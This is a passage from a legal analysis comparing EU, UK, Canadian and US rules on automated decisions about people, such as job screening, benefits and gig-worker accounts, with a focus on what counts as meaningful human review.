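| High-risk duties for other older systems | Only after a significant change to the design |

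The last row could matter a great deal to job applicants, because the high-risk duties won't apply to screening software that the vendor first sells before 2 December 2027 and never significantly redesigns. According to the regulation's preamble, the vendor can keep selling copies of the same model without meeting those duties. Vendors that regularly redesign their products will lose this exemption, which gives a vendor with an old, faulty model a reason not to redesign it. The 2030 deadline applies to systems for public authorities even if nobody changes them, so the benefits agency can't wait indefinitely.

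Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the EU's official standards can presume it meets the corresponding duties. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the others. Until those are ready, a provider must work out for itself what counts as enough accuracy or adequate human oversight.

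The status of Article 86 is unclear. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* points out that duties the amendments don't address keep their original dates, which would make Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. An applicant who asks for an explanation before then may be told that the software isn't legally high-risk yet. After that, the exemption for older systems raises the same difficulty.

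The amendments also immediately relax a duty on employers, who no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of AI knowledge among their staff, only to take measures that support its development. The stricter requirement that overseers of high-risk systems be competent remains in Article 26, but it also does not apply until December 2027.

A new Article 4a lets providers and deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias if other data is not enough. They must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or no longer need to keep it. Nationality and sex are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so testing with those was already easier. The article expressly creates no duty for deployers to look for bias.

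### The Platform Work Directive

About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Companies such as Uber and Deliveroo use algorithms to hire these workers, assign their tasks, set their pay and dismiss them. The Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives workers both systemic and individual human control in consecutive articles.

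Article 10 is mainly about the system. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how decisions that its systems make or support affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment. Workers' representatives take part and receive the results. The platform needs enough competent staff for this, with the authority to override decisions, and must not punish them for doing so. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that violated workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which may include changing the system or ending its use. Article 10 also has one strict rule for individual cases, that a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

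Article 11 lets a worker demand an explanation of a decision and discuss it with a contact person. For serious decisions, such as refusing payment or closing an account, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply in writing with its reasons. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to stop the system from making such decisions again.

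That last duty makes the pairing unusually strong. If an app closes a courier's account because it mistook a broken phone for fraud, the platform must reopen the account and look for whatever would make the system repeat the mistake. A regulator could check this by comparing the complaints file with the system's change log. The evaluation every two years also covers couriers who never complained.

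All of this depends on national legislation, and most countries were late. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. The day before, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three countries that had adopted the required laws (Italy, Slovakia and Estonia), with about half of the other 24 debating bills. Stawiska (2026) reported a final total of four in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, judging from Haász's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026). In Germany, the chamber that represents the states had recently asked the government to present a bill, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) noted a month before the deadline in *Employees without Employers*. On deadline day, the Commission urged governments to write the directive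 into law "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

If a country misses the deadline for writing an EU directive into national law, a courier there normally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can, and the courier may be able to claim damages from the state. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

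### What the refused applicant gets

The warehouse applicant should start with the GDPR's right of access, which applies whether or not a person made the decision. The company normally has a month to provide the personal data it holds. If the file wrongly shows one year of experience, the applicant can demand a correction. But correcting the record doesn't oblige the company to reopen the application.

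For that, the applicant has to argue that the rejection was solely automated. The argument is strong because the recruiter pressed a button for the whole list and opened no CVs. The company might respond that the number of applications made automation necessary. European data protection authorities accept in their guidance that this may be true when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but it is harder to argue with 2,000. Even if the company is right, it must provide human intervention on request. Somebody with the power to put the applicant back on the list should then read the CV.

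The applicant can also complain to the data protection authority, which can help later applicants by ordering the company to change or stop its processing. If the misreading mostly affects foreign date formats, for example, equality law may provide another route, but the pattern is hard to prove. In the *Meister* case (2012), the EU Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else. However, a court may consider an employer's refusal to disclose any information when deciding whether there is evidence of discrimination.

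| Law | What it gives the applicant | What it requires of the system |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, in force | Access, correction and, if the decision was solely automated, an explanation and human intervention | Accurate data and a risk assessment, from the employer |
| Equality law, in force | Compensation for proven discrimination | No unjustified discriminatory effect |
| AI Act, from December 2027 for new or redesigned systems | Notice that the employer uses AI, and an explanation of its role | Risk management, data checks, accuracy and an override from the vendor, and monitoring by the employer |
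| Platform Work Directive, where transposed | Review within two weeks, if the person works through an app | Evaluation at least every two years |

None of these laws entitles the applicant to the job, and the company may have filled it before a person reads the CV. Individual control works better for a benefit claim, which an agency can still pay after an appeal. In hiring, a correction may come too late to help, so the applicant depends more on the vendor and employer having tested the software beforehand.

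### The United Kingdom and Canada

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since loosened its version of Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, generally permits solely automated decisions but keeps tighter limits on significant ones that use sensitive data. After a significant automated decision, the organisation must inform the person, hear their objections, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. British law therefore relies more on people asking for review, the feature of individual rights that Huq objected to.

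The 2025 act defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The act doesn't say how much time, information or authority a reviewer needs, but ministers can specify by regulation what does or doesn't count as meaningful. They could use this power to set a clear minimum standard or to approve a weak one. Duties about the system, such as accuracy and risk assessment, remain in the general data protection rules.

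Canada's 2019 Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires more control when the stakes are higher. It applies to federal departments, even when a system only helps an official decide. Before launching a system, a department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publish the result. The assessment gives the system a level from I, for brief and easily reversible effects, to IV, for irreversible ones.

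At every level, the department must test for bias, monitor outcomes and tell people how to challenge a decision. The system may decide without direct human involvement at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. A benefits agency in Canada might therefore automate payments more easily than refusals. Canada's immigration department similarly uses models that can approve eligibility for routine visitor visa applications but never refuse an application.

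The published assessment is good evidence of what a department promised but weaker evidence of how the system performs, because the department answers the questionnaire itself. The directive is an internal government policy, so it doesn't bind private employers or provincial benefit offices, and breaking it doesn't lead to the fines available under the GDPR.

### The United States

The US has no general federal law on automated decisions, so people's rights depend on the kind of decision. A lender that refuses credit must provide specific reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them, whether or not it used an algorithm. An employer that plans to reject someone because of an outside background report must first supply a copy, and the person can dispute errors in it. These rights help people correct individual facts. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that a state must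 offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), an American court protected individual judges' discretion but did little about the system. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin judge had sentenced to six years in prison, argued that using a COMPAS risk score produced by a secret method violated due process. The state supreme court allowed the score as long as it didn't determine the sentence, and required judges to give independent reasons. It also required a written warning to judges that the method was secret, relied on data about groups, might disproportionately classify minority defendants as high-risk, and needed regular monitoring. But it didn't make an audit a condition of using the score. The evidence that a judge had complied would be the judge's own reasons, and a judge can write good reasons for a sentence that the score influenced.

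Federal agencies have more systematic rules for their own AI. A memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, gave them until April 2026 to introduce minimum safeguards for "high-impact" systems. They must test these systems before use, assess their impact, monitor their performance and train their operators. They must also offer affected people timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. An agency must stop using a system that doesn't comply unless a senior official grants a waiver.

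State and local rules cover more private decisions. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit of some hiring tools. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have explicitly applied discrimination law to automated systems, including those that only assist a human. They also require employers to keep relevant records for four years. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, but the legislature postponed it before it could take effect. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, although an executive order can't repeal them.

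People can also sue the system's vendor for discrimination. In 2024 a federal judge let a rejected job applicant sue the software company Workday on the theory that it had acted as employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed an age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. These rulings make it harder for a vendor to argue that only its customers are legally responsible for the results, though they didn't decide whether Workday discriminated.

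### Decisions with a nominal reviewer

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only "solely" automated decisions. Under guidance that European data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an employer cannot avoid it by adding a person who approves everything. For the review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Later Dutch guidance adds detail about workload and training.

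Courts have also looked at what reviewers do. When drivers challenged Uber's decisions to deactivate their accounts for alleged fraud, a Dutch court accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff had been sufficiently involved. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in several of the cases, finding that Uber hadn't shown that the human involvement was much more than symbolic. This puts pressure on organisations to keep evidence of real review, such as the documents that staff opened and the cases where they changed the result.

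Under the SCHUFA ruling, a score can itself be the decision even if a bank employee signs off on it. A reviewer who properly investigates may still give a score some weight, but the court didn't say exactly when a person "draws strongly" on one. The warehouse company's vendor probably processes applications on the company's behalf, so the company would remain the main target of a claim.

California's privacy regulations contain a more precise test. From January 2027, businesses that already use automated technology for significant decisions must give notice and, with exceptions, let people opt out. The rules apply if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To avoid them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The warehouse recruiter would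 fail this test because they analysed nothing. The test still doesn't require reviewers to be good at finding errors.

New York City's hiring law gives employers too much room to exempt themselves. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if an employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters have the final say and that no audit is due. In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from 18 and the required notices from 13. They couldn't tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because outsiders can't see how much weight a recruiter gives a score.

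Under the AI Act, a system used in an Annex III area is not high-risk if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does preparatory work. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Scoring applicants on their likely performance is profiling, so a vendor whose software does this can't use the exemption by claiming that it only prepares a list for the recruiter.

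These tests treat the recruiter's click very differently:

| Law | What brings a decision within its scope | Effect of a reviewer who approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated, with a significant effect | None, if the regulator or court discovers how review works |
| AI Act, Annex III | The system's intended use | None for systems that profile people |
| Platform Work Directive | An automated system took or supported the decision | None for explanation and review |
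| UK act of 2025 | No meaningful human involvement | None in principle, but ministers can define "meaningful" |
| Canada's directive | A federal system makes or assists with the decision | None |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The output is a principal basis for a significant decision | None, because human oversight doesn't exempt a system |
| California's privacy regulations | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | None, if the reviewer doesn't analyse the case |
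| New York City's hiring law | The score is the only, weightiest or overruling factor | May take the tool outside the law if the employer says other factors count for more |

Laws that cover assisted decisions are easier to enforce, because a regulator doesn't have to establish what a recruiter was thinking. But they also cover many harmless tools, such as software that sorts CVs by date. Canada deals with this by requiring less for low-impact systems, and the AI Act by exempting some minor tasks. Either approach seems better than making protection depend on whether a person gave the final approval.
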